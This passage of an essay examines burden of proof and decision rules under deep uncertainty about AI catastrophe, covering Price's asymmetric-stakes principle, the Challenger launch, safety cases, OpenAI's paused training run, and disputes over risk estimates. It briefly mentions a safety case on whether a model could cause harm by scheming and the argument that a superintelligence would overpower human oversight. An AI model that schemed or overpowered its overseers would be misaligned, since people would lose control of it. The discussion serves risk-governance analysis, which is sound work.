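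Most disputes about AI catastrophe are probably not mix-ups of this kind. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and judged 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs incompatible. If the speakers had mostly been applying different standards, more of the pairs should have been compatible, since "this is worth studying" doesn't contradict "this probably won't happen". For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

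Koçak and colleagues sorted premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values, but had no category for how much evidence a speaker demands. Speakers often leave their values and definitions unstated, and may do the same with their standards of proof.

### Big bang, low bar

Price's slogan stands for the rule in safety engineering that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had made the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at their supplier, Thiokol, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that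 launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials were scornful, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, after which the managers overruled their engineers.

A needless delay would have cost money and caused some embarrassment, but launching wrongly killed seven people, so the engineers could justify a delay without showing that the seals would probably fail. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the actual risk was about 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, an engineer could expect the shuttle to survive and still be right to recommend waiting. Boisjoly later told the commission investigating the accident that his team had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally somebody had to prove it safe.

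Price argues that when one mistake is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal. A criminal court puts the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is ten times as bad, then under the formula the court should convict only when guilt is more than about 91 per cent likely. Emergency rooms, by contrast, accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Wrongly ignoring an AI catastrophe would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one, so Price puts the heavier burden on those who want to set the concern aside. He notes that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

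No argument about superintelligence could show that the risk is that low. As Ord and colleagues pointed out, an estimate of one in ten million is worth little if there is even a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed. Critics of the catastrophe argument could therefore never justify dropping the subject. That is tolerable if it means that some people go on studying the risk, but much harder to accept if it means that nobody may build advanced AI, because a false alarm would then deprive humanity of whatever cures and wealth the technology would have brought. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as losing those benefits, the threshold for a ban under the formula is about 0.1 per cent. If it would be 20 times as bad, the threshold is nearly 5 per cent. Price's principle is enough to answer *Nature*, but a case for a ban also needs an estimate of the harm the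 ban would do.

Price grants that it is reasonable to worry that his principle would forbid almost anything, since a person can always claim that the resulting disaster would be enormous. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. He says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the worry hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim for disaster there are far from tiny.

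Relying on expertise lets us dismiss a stranger's wild threat, but it doesn't help much when experts disagree, and Price accepts that major figures are on both sides. His other answer assumes that the probabilities people claim deserve some weight, which many critics deny.

### Where the small probability comes from

Critics often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a slogan the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of one in a million. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises this to about 1 in 10,000. That ratio would have to be about 10,000 to raise the probability to 1 per cent, and about a million to raise it to 50 per cent.

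Sagan's slogan is compatible with Price's. Price's is about how probable a danger has to be before it matters, and Sagan's is about how much evidence it takes to raise a low initial probability to that level. Someone who accepts both still needs to know the initial probability.

The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Chappell have argued about this in connection with the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The hypothesis matters because preventing one catastrophe achieves little if another follows. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per century, humanity will survive for nine more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk raises that average only to ten. But if the risk will soon become negligible, getting through this century could secure a future of many millions of years.

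Thorstad had argued that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, and that preventing existential catastrophes may therefore be less important than people think. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that "probably false" isn't enough. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in a model on which preventing a catastrophe gains one century, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a model on which it gains a million. The expected gain is

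$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 10{,}001$$

centuries. Raising her confidence in the modest model to 99.99 per cent still leaves an expected gain of about 101. To show that the stakes are low in expectation, she has to show that the high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely, or that some equally large harm cancels the gain.

Thorstad calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit. He complains that people who use it leave his objections to a claim unanswered, assign the claim a modest-sounding probability without new evidence, and rely on the enormous stakes to justify their conclusion. He doesn't dispute multiplying the probability by the stakes. But anyone can use the gambit to support any conclusion by describing a suitable scenario. Thorstad's example is a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever.

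He also argues that very low probabilities are normal for detailed claims about the far future, because at most a hundred incompatible claims can each have a 1 per cent chance. The hypothesis that produces the largest stakes is especially detailed. It requires that risk is very high now, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stays low without exception for perhaps a million years. If a conclusion depends on three separate claims and each gets 1 per cent given the others, the combined probability is one in a million, which would cancel the million in Chappell's favour.

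Chappell answers that he was explaining how expected value works, and that his 1 per cent was only an illustration. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* allows a person to give a claim a vanishingly small credence if she sincerely thinks this is warranted, and Chappell would dismiss a mugger's threats this way. But he thinks Thorstad unfairly treats his own sense of what is implausible as the neutral starting point and asks everyone else for extensive argument.

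Chappell is right that a critic can't dismiss an enormous stake by showing only that it is improbable. But someone who is 99 per cent confident in a low-stakes model needn't give the remaining 1 per cent to a high-stakes one. If the favoured model is wrong, another low-stakes model may be right, just as the world may still be in danger if an argument for catastrophe is unsound. The remaining probability has to be divided among all the alternatives, and deciding how to divide it requires the kind of argument Thorstad asks for. He also needs an argument for a figure as low as one in a million, because showing that many stories about the future are silly doesn't show that this one is.

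The same distinction applies to the catastrophe argument. Carlsmith gave reasons for each of his six probabilities, so a critic can dispute them one at a time. Someone who says only that the risk of doom "must be at least 1 per cent" is using the gambit.

### Safety cases

In some dangerous industries, an operator has to prove that a machine is safe before using it, in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts from a main claim, such as "this robot will not injure the people working beside it", and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. A safety case requires the developer to explain why things won't go wrong, whereas a default-outcome argument requires critics to describe how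 they would.

The developer also has to look for defeaters and answer them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use a method called Assurance 2.0, which examines a case from three sides: whether the argument works if nobody challenges it, whether it survives the challenges, and how much doubt remains. They list questions that help people find defeaters, including these:

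| Question about the safety case | What it might uncover |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence for one part weaken another part? | Claims that can't all be true |
| Do the key terms keep the same meaning throughout? | An inference that depends on switching between meanings |
| Does it leave out awkward facts or dissenting experts? | Evidence that would change the conclusion |
| Does it hold together only because its authors drew the system's boundary narrowly? | A danger just outside the boundary |
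| Does it absorb anomalies too easily? | A claim that nothing could count against |

Most of these questions are meant to find undercutting defeaters. A "yes" to the question about boundaries, for instance, would be a reason to doubt that the case establishes safety, but not a reason to think the system is dangerous. The same questions are useful for testing arguments on either side. Müller and Cannon's objection that the catastrophe argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, for example, answers the question about key terms.

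Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented company that wants to use an AI system to write software for its robots, which work alongside people. They began with a real safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that its model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. But that case covered only use inside Google, and they took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while the invented company wanted to keep its losses below $10 million. When they tried to justify general use of the model, they found defeaters they couldn't answer. They then narrowed the use to writing product code, added controls, and replaced the decision to deploy with a decision to pay for more controls and evidence. So when a safety case fails, the developer can often ask permission for something more limited.

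Barrett and colleagues also sketched the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the same form. The book's main claim rests on four others: that current techniques can produce a superintelligence, that it would not be aligned with human survival, that it would overpower human oversight, and that the first lethal failure would be final. Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could dismiss all the significant defeaters. Nothing like a superintelligence has existed before, so people can't check the conclusion or the argument against experience and have to judge the quality of the reasoning.

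A safety case for a superintelligence would face the same difficulty as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, so this result is not necessarily a defeat for them. If neither side can complete its case, developers may build a superintelligence if critics have to prove it dangerous, but not if developers have to prove it safe.

The choice between these rules has to depend on how much harm each kind of error would do, as Price argues. Barrett and colleagues say that a country that signed a treaty to stop might lose economic, medical and military benefits, and fall behind countries that refused to sign or broke the terms. They note that a country that signed could leave later, and one that stayed out could join later. But joining later is impossible if the catastrophe happens first, which is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on developers. That reason is weaker if one country's restraint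 would merely hand the project to a less careful country.

### OpenAI's change of standard

OpenAI has moved its own burden of proof to an earlier stage. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before releasing it. The framework extended this requirement to development only for models at the higher "Critical" level. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results, without anyone first having to show that the run would end badly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

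The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* turned this into a general principle. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally this would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a case for an AI model can be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought implementing it fully would be a huge improvement.

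OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The reviewers it describes are OpenAI's own staff and a committee of its foundation's board. The Greek news site InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that OpenAI's leaders then proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to cross a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what part governments would play.

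A burden of proof protects people only if somebody can rule that a developer hasn't met it. NASA required proof that a launch was safe, but its officials reversed that rule in a single evening because they wanted to launch. An AI company that judges its own safety case could be tempted to do the same.

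## Choosing under deep uncertainty

A burden of proof usually comes with a threshold, and judging whether a risk exceeds it requires an estimate of the risk's probability. A doctor can use the records of thousands of earlier patients to estimate whether chest pain is more than 1 per cent likely to mean a heart attack. There are no earlier cases of superintelligence to consult, and informed people's estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

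In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight calls measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserves "uncertainty" for the kind we can't measure. In this sense, a roulette player faces risk, while someone investing in a kind of business that has never existed faces uncertainty.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research organisation RAND, use the broader idea of deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, at least one of the following:

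- which model describes how the main forces affect one another
- what probabilities to give the uncertain quantities in the model
- how good or bad the possible outcomes would be

People disagree about how to model superintelligence, how likely each outcome is, and how good or bad each outcome would be. The dispute over whether training an AI resembles evolution or dog breeding is about the model, and more precise measurements won't help until people know what to measure. Even if they agreed on every probability, they could still disagree about whether a future in which AI governs kindly would be a catastrophe.

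### A range instead of a number

Someone who can't defend a single probability may still be able to rule some out. She might have good reasons to reject any figure below 5 per cent or above 60 per cent, but no reason to prefer one figure in that range over another. We can represent her opinion by the set of all probabilities in the range, and call each one admissible. When new evidence arrives, she updates each of them by Bayes' theorem, and the range may narrow.

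The main argument for using sets of probabilities is that a single probability can't distinguish evenly balanced evidence from a lack of evidence. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one holding 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holding 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains this. If they think red is less than 50 per cent likely there, they should think black is more than 50 per cent likely, and prefer that urn when black wins. A range of probabilities explains the preference if people are cautious when the range is wide.

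Critics reply that a person's bets imply a single probability, whether or not she admits to having one. In the online debate about Bertrand's chord, the defender of counting arguments imagined a bet on a superintelligence in a separate reality, where its behaviour can't affect us. You win a billion dollars if it spares everyone there and pay one cent if it doesn't. He said it would be absurd to refuse, and that accepting implies a probability. His opponent answered that he would take lopsided bets like this one but might decline bets near even odds.

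A person can give that answer and still have a range of probabilities. Accepting the billion-dollar bet shows only that she thinks survival is more likely than about one in a hundred billion. To find a single probability, we would need one price at which she switches directly from buying a bet to selling it, and there may be a wide gap between the highest price at which she would buy and the lowest at which she would sell.

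The gap can cost her money, though. Suppose one ticket pays 100 if some event happens, another pays 100 if it doesn't, and each costs 45. If her probability for the event ranges from 0.05 to 0.6, the first ticket is worth between 5 and 60 to her and the second between 40 and 95, so she might refuse both. Together they cost 90 and are certain to pay 100. She can avoid this mistake if she hears about both tickets in advance, but not if the second offer comes as a surprise.

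A government deciding whether to allow a project can't abstain, because the project either goes ahead today or it doesn't. If the government has only a range of probabilities, it also needs a rule for choosing between the two.

### Four rules for one decision

Suppose that a project has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, which would cost 100 units. Delaying the project costs 10 units and halves $p$, because engineers use the time to make it safer. The expected cost is $100p$ for proceeding and $10 + 50p$ for delay, so delay is better when

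$$100p > 10 + 50p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.2$$

If all we know is that $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.6, we could use any of these rules:

- **Best guess:** choose the most reasonable single value of $p$ and take the option with the lower expected cost.
- **Best worst case:** find each option's highest expected cost over the whole range, and take the option for which this is lowest.
- **Least maximum regret:** an option's regret at a given $p$ is how much more it costs than the best option at that $p$. Take the option whose largest regret is smallest.
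- **Permissive rule:** allow any option that is best for at least one admissible value of $p$.

| Option | Expected cost if $p = 0.05$ | Expected cost if $p = 0.6$ | Highest expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 5 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Delay | 12.5 | 40 | 40 | 7.5 |

The worst-case and regret rules both favour delay. The permissive rule allows either option, since proceeding is better at 0.05 and delay is better at 0.6. The best-guess rule favours delay for someone who guesses 0.3 and proceeding for someone who guesses 0.15, so it does not resolve the original disagreement.

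Suppose that new evidence narrows the range to between 0.05 and 0.15. The loss from proceeding is then between 5 and 15, and the loss from delay is between 12.5 and 17.5. Proceeding has the smaller loss at every value in the range, so all four rules favour it. Even someone who always prepares for the worst case can therefore change her mind, as long as evidence can lower the top of her range.

The two cautious rules don't always agree. If the range were 0.01 to 0.3, the worst-case rule would favour delay, because the largest possible loss is 30 from proceeding and 25 from delay. The regret rule would favour proceeding, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 9.5 for delay. In this example the worst-case rule depends only on the top of the range, so someone could determine the choice just by persuading others not to rule out a high enough figure.

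The regret rule has a stranger defect, because an option it rejects can change how it ranks the others. Suppose $p$ again ranges from 0.05 to 0.6, and somebody proposes a rushed version of the project that brings a gain of 30 but doubles $p$ (up to a maximum of 1). Its largest regret is 35, so the rule rejects it. But rushing would be the best option if $p$ were 0.05, and this raises the largest regret to 32.5 for delay and 25 for proceeding. The rule now favours proceeding over delay.

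The permissive rule doesn't require us to assume more than we know, but it gives a government little guidance. It even allows each step of a foolish plan, such as starting a delay and then abandoning it before engineers have made anything safer. The government would then suffer the drawbacks of the delay without any benefit.

We also have to decide what counts as a "case" in the worst-case rule. The worst outcome is a catastrophe whether we proceed or delay, but the loss is 100 if we proceed and 110 if we delay. Someone who compared only these outcomes, and ignored their probabilities, would proceed however dangerous the project was.

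### Precaution

Governments often appeal to the precautionary principle when dealing with uncertain dangers. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, explains that in the weak version of the principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason not to take precautions against serious harm. In the strong version, that uncertainty is a reason to take precautions, so if we can't rule out serious harm, we must act to prevent it. Critics say that the strong version lacks a justification, is vague, and ignores that every policy carries some risk of harm.

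The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to meet these criticisms in 2006 by limiting the principle to situations in which it is reasonable to choose the option with the best worst case. He took three conditions from John Rawls:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
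- The other options have outcomes that they can't accept.

Gardiner added that the threats have to be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the principle by inventing a frightening story.

An argument for delaying superintelligence seems to meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. It fits the condition about gains less well, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. The guaranteed minimum is also a problem, because the catastrophe may still happen after a delay that halves the danger. A permanent and perfectly enforced ban would guarantee more but give up far more of the gains.

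*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that Gardiner's principle doesn't capture our intuitions about precaution as well as he claims. The paper proposes a handful of practices from navigation that together capture those intuitions better, and that nobody could rank from weak to strong. If that is right, we shouldn't begin by asking how strong a precautionary principle to adopt.

Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle, published in 2015, requires precautions to be proportional to the threat. He divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the principle that recommends it doesn't also forbid it. Efficiency means that, among the consistent precautions, we should prefer those with the least harmful side effects.

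Consistency matters most when the precaution could itself lead to disaster. During a delay, a less careful country might build the same system, or a pandemic might arrive that the system could have helped to stop. Let $q$ be the probability of a catastrophe caused by delay, also costing 100, and assume for simplicity that both catastrophes can't happen. The expected cost of delay becomes

$$10 + 50p + 100q$$

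If $q$ is 0.05, delay is better only when $p$ is above 0.3. Suppose we know only that $q$ is between 0 and 0.25, while $p$ is still between 0.05 and 0.6. The worst-case loss is now 65 for delay and 60 for proceeding. The largest regret is 32.5 for delay and 20 for proceeding. Both cautious rules now favor proceeding instead of delay, although the project is as dangerous as before.

Gardiner's conditions don't help here, because the delay has unacceptable outcomes too. Steel's consistency requirement at least identifies the problem, which is that a principle such as "avoid anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe" forbids both options and so can't be used to recommend delay. An advocate of delay could set a higher standard of evidence and argue that only the danger from AI meets it. She could also look for a different precaution, such as an agreement under which rival countries slow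 down together. If the evidence for both dangers is equally good and no such precaution exists, Steel's requirement doesn't determine which option to choose.

Buchak's alternative takes the losses from precaution into account. She thinks reasonable people can differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes compared with good ones, even if they agree on the probabilities. For example, a cautious person might weight the better of two outcomes by the square of its probability and give the rest of the weight to the worse one. If $p$ is 0.15, proceeding avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.85. The square of this is 0.7225, so catastrophe gets the remaining weight of 0.2775, and proceeding has a weighted loss of 27.75. The same calculation gives delay a weighted loss of about 24.4. The cautious person should therefore delay, although delay has the higher expected loss. For this person,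 the threshold for delay is a $p$ of about 11 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

This kind of caution matters most in decisions that people make only once, and humanity would get only one chance with an extinction-level danger. Someone offered a hundred coin flips, each paying ten dollars for heads and nothing for tails, would almost certainly win close to 500 dollars. She should prefer the flips to a guaranteed 400 dollars unless she is extremely cautious. If she were offered only one flip, she might reasonably prefer a guaranteed four dollars.

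Buchak argues that when we don't know how other people feel about risk, we should presume that they would give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. Future people can't tell us how they feel, so she favours climate policies even when they are very costly to the present generation and the risk of disaster is fairly small. Her theory still requires probabilities, so it answers a different question from Gardiner's. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends her kind of approach, arguing that aversion to risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities.

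### Pascal's mugging

Giving extra weight to disasters makes it more urgent to decide which disasters to take seriously. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a man with no weapon asks for your wallet, which contains £100, and promises to come back tomorrow with £1,000. You refuse because you think the chance that he will is far below one in ten. He then raises his offer. If you think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he has magical powers and will keep his word, he only needs to promise something worth more than £100 quadrillion to you, perhaps trillions of years of happy life. A person who always maximises expected value seems to have to hand over the wallet.

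Philosophers have suggested several ways to refuse. She could hold that there is a limit to how valuable any outcome can be. She could lower the probability at least as fast as the promise grows, because a man promising a trillion years is even less believable than one promising a thousand. Or she could ignore all probabilities below some cut-off. But a cut-off is risky, because a person can face thousands of dangers that each fall below it but are serious together.

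The argument for delay in the worked case has a different structure. The catastrophe is only ten times as bad as the delay, and the decision depends on whether $p$ is above 20 per cent. The argument doesn't rely on astronomical numbers of future people. Someone may disagree with Price and think the real probability of disaster from AI is tiny, but that is a dispute about the evidence, and the mugging doesn't support her view of it.

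Some arguments about AI resemble Pascal's mugging, because a danger can be large while one person's influence on it is tiny. If a donor's £100 lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion, and she justifies the gift by multiplying that figure by all the people who might live over the next billion years, she is reasoning as the mugger wants her to. A government whose policy would halve the risk can justify it without that kind of reasoning.

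### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the evidence behind the larger probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all of them fail for AI.

A forecaster could estimate risk from the record of similar events, as car insurers do. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Alternatively, a forecaster could calculate the risk from a reliable theory. That works reasonably well for asteroids, which are a purely physical problem, but AI risk depends on future technology and on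 what governments do.

The remaining way is to ask people for their judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events, was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero. Participants spent several months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

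A forecaster can greatly exaggerate the probability of rare disasters and still have an excellent record. We therefore can't decide whose estimates of such disasters to trust just by comparing ordinary records. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same except that she never goes below 1 per cent, so when the true figure is one in a million, she exaggerates it by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse using one common scoring method, and about a trillion using another.

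They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring method also infinitely penalizes anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err upwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last objection is political. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If the only support for a restriction is an estimate its authors can't explain, the people it harms have a fair complaint. They think it would be reckless to stop AI development because of a guess of 1 per cent, even though a 1 per cent chance of killing billions of people looks enormous in a cost-benefit calculation.

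In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies that everyone relies on estimates, even people who refuse to give numbers. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor describe policies as helpful even if the risk is "negligible", and say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, which raises the question of how much the policies would help and how much the restrictions would hurt. She adds that numbers let us track how opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent on 11 February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February, although one news outlet had told its readers in the week of the second forecast that it would not.

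In the Ukraine case, forecasters could follow troop movements from day to day and learned the answer within weeks, so their forecast doesn't show that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction. But Hickman also gives an invented example that supports her case better than she may have intended. In it, someone who thinks the chance of extinction from AI is one in a million says she would raise this to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which she thinks is 1 per cent likely. These figures can't all be right, because a 1 per cent chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. A reader can find the inconsistency only because Hickman used numbers instead of writing "very unlikely" each time.

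The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, offers another reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group points out that Narayanan and Kapoor treat the danger from a superintelligence as speculative but not the danger of nuclear war, although forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too. It cites two groups of skilled forecasters whose estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war differed tenfold. It also recalls early March 2020, when some people thought predictions of a global pandemic relied on too many unproven assumptions. In the group's view, those people were treating great uncertainty as evidence of safety. The example is selective, as the group partly admits by mentioning the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, and the world had seen many pandemics before. But the point about uncertainty is sound. If we know only that $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.6, we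 have no more right to act as though it were 0.05 than 0.6.

Price also argues that doing nothing is one of the options. When people can't avoid a choice, they have to use whatever rough and disputed judgements the experts can offer. Thiokol's engineers, for example, had to judge the risk without large statistical trials of frozen O-rings.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against treating a survey average as a measurement. It doesn't support their own view that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. As a commenter on their essay pointed out, if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Their political objection to policies that rest on controversial beliefs also applies more widely than they intend. The AI Futures Project asks whether it would exclude rules against bias in AI, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor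 want to address.

Another reader raised a problem with estimating a default risk from AI. With an asteroid, we can ask what would happen if people did nothing. But AI poses no danger unless people build it, and companies routinely make their systems more controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. So it's unclear which safety work to exclude when we imagine that nobody makes a special effort. Two forecasters who exclude different work will give different estimates, even if they agree about everything else.

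### Robust choices

Lempert and his RAND colleagues try to avoid depending on a disputed number by asking which actions today would serve our long-term interests in many different futures, rather than what the future will bring. They use computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining a guess about how the world works with a possible strategy. They then search for robust strategies, which do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of scenarios and by the standards of people with different values. Computers are useful here because they can look for counterexamples to a plan that the people who made it have come to favor.

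They tested the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy was robust, but strategies that could change as new information arrived did better. The researchers favoured one with a "safety valve", which lets people relax an environmental target if it proves too expensive. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that methods based on prediction can undermine trust when the uncertainty is deep. In a dispute about AI, for example, each side could easily pick the forecast that suited it.

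Whether a strategy counts as robust depends on which scenarios somebody judged plausible enough to include. If none of them involves a superintelligence taking over, a strategy that ignores that danger may look robust.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position by different reasoning. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection, and more technical expertise in government. They also count the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures, and Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, reports that the two camps largely agree on near-term priorities.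 People can adopt measures like these without first settling whether catastrophe is the default outcome.

The agreement ends when a policy reduces one danger but increases another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour spreading AI widely, including by letting anyone download models, so that defenders have good tools and no company becomes too powerful. They accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend it cautiously for now, and want governments to be ready to change course. However, if the evidence later pointed to serious danger, governments could stop new releases, but neither they nor the developers could recall models that thousands of people had already copied.

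A restriction is easier to reverse in principle, though governments don't always reverse it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) warns that limits on AI could grow into a permanent expansion of state power. In its historical examples, American controls on encryption software in the 1990s eventually gave way to court rulings and policy changes, but the surveillance powers that followed terrorist attacks with dynamite lasted much longer. An expiry date would make a restriction easier to lift, but it couldn't restore the time researchers had lost or undo the lead a rival had gained.

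### Waiting for evidence

When one option is irreversible and the other isn't, it can be worth paying to wait. Return to the project with $p$ between 0.05 and 0.6, and suppose for simplicity that $p$ is equally likely to be at either end. Someone who has to choose today should delay, at an average cost of 26.25. If a series of tests could first show which value is correct, she would proceed when $p$ is 0.05, at a cost of 5, and choose the full delay when it is 0.6, at a cost of 40. The average is then

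$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 40 = 22.5$$

The tests are therefore worth up to 3.75 units, so a short pause to run them makes sense if the loss from delay is smaller. Someone who proceeded at once couldn't use the results.

The tests are worth this much only if they can distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one. If both would behave equally well in them, the results wouldn't change her decision, and the pause would be wasted. A year in which nobody studies the system wouldn't help either, because the range would stay as wide as it was.

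Narayanan and Kapoor would object that people often learn about a technology by using it. They expect an AI system to prove itself in unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. This is a good reason to proceed in small steps if people would survive a failure and learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would not survive a failure at the last step, so on their view the evidence has to come before that step. A government could combine the two approaches by allowing wider use of systems too weak to cause a catastrophe and requiring a pause before developers train a much stronger one.

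The government would also need to decide in advance what results would end the pause. In the worked case, all four rules favour proceeding once the whole range lies below 0.2, and delay once it lies above. If the range still includes values on both sides of 0.2 after the tests, the government will have to say which rule it is using.
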